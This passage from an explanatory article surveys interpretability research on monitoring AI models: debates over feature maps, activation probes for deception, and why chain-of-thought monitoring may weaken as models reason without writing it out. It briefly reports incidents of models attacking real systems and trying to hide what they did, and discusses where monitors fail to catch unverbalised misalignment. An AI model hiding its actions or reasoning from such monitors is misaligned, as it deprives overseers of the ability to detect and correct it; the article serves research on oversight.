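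The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a less flattering reason for the wider change of mood, which is that researchers gave up hope of finding one technique that would do everything. In its account, maps of features had worked well on tiny models, but on real ones different teams got different maps, and features that seemed to have clear meanings turned out to be vague. The maps also generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

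Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had objected earlier in 2025 that a search for deception that finds nothing may simply have missed it. This is a strong argument against treating a monitor that flags nothing as proof of safety. A probe is still worth adding to other defences if it catches some extra cases and needs almost no extra compute.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, defends the aim of full understanding. The best support for his view may be the nested-list circuit, which let researchers predict the model's mistakes on long lists. A probe trained on past failures doesn't give such warning of a new kind of failure. The weakness of this case is that researchers can follow circuits this way only in models far smaller than the ones that need monitoring.

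Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted over the past year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously focused on understanding networks fully by taking them apart into interpretable components. It was now also looking for new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

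The team wants to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly, partly because monitoring text may become less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to explain incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide what they had done.

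The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats internal activations as one of several things to monitor. The disagreement between Nanda and Gao matters less in the short term for an overseer who can combine these sources. Both positions allow for using probes now, but they differ on whether researchers should also keep working towards an account complete enough to show that something is absent.

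Under the new priorities, live monitors would have to do more than the Gemini, Claude and Rakuten systems have had to do. Those systems check for attack requests, weapons information and personal data, all of which people can label by reading text. Lindsey's team wants to catch misalignment that a model does not put into words. To train and test a probe for that, researchers need reliable examples of a model's hidden aims. Nanda and two colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers did not yet have such examples for strategic deception.
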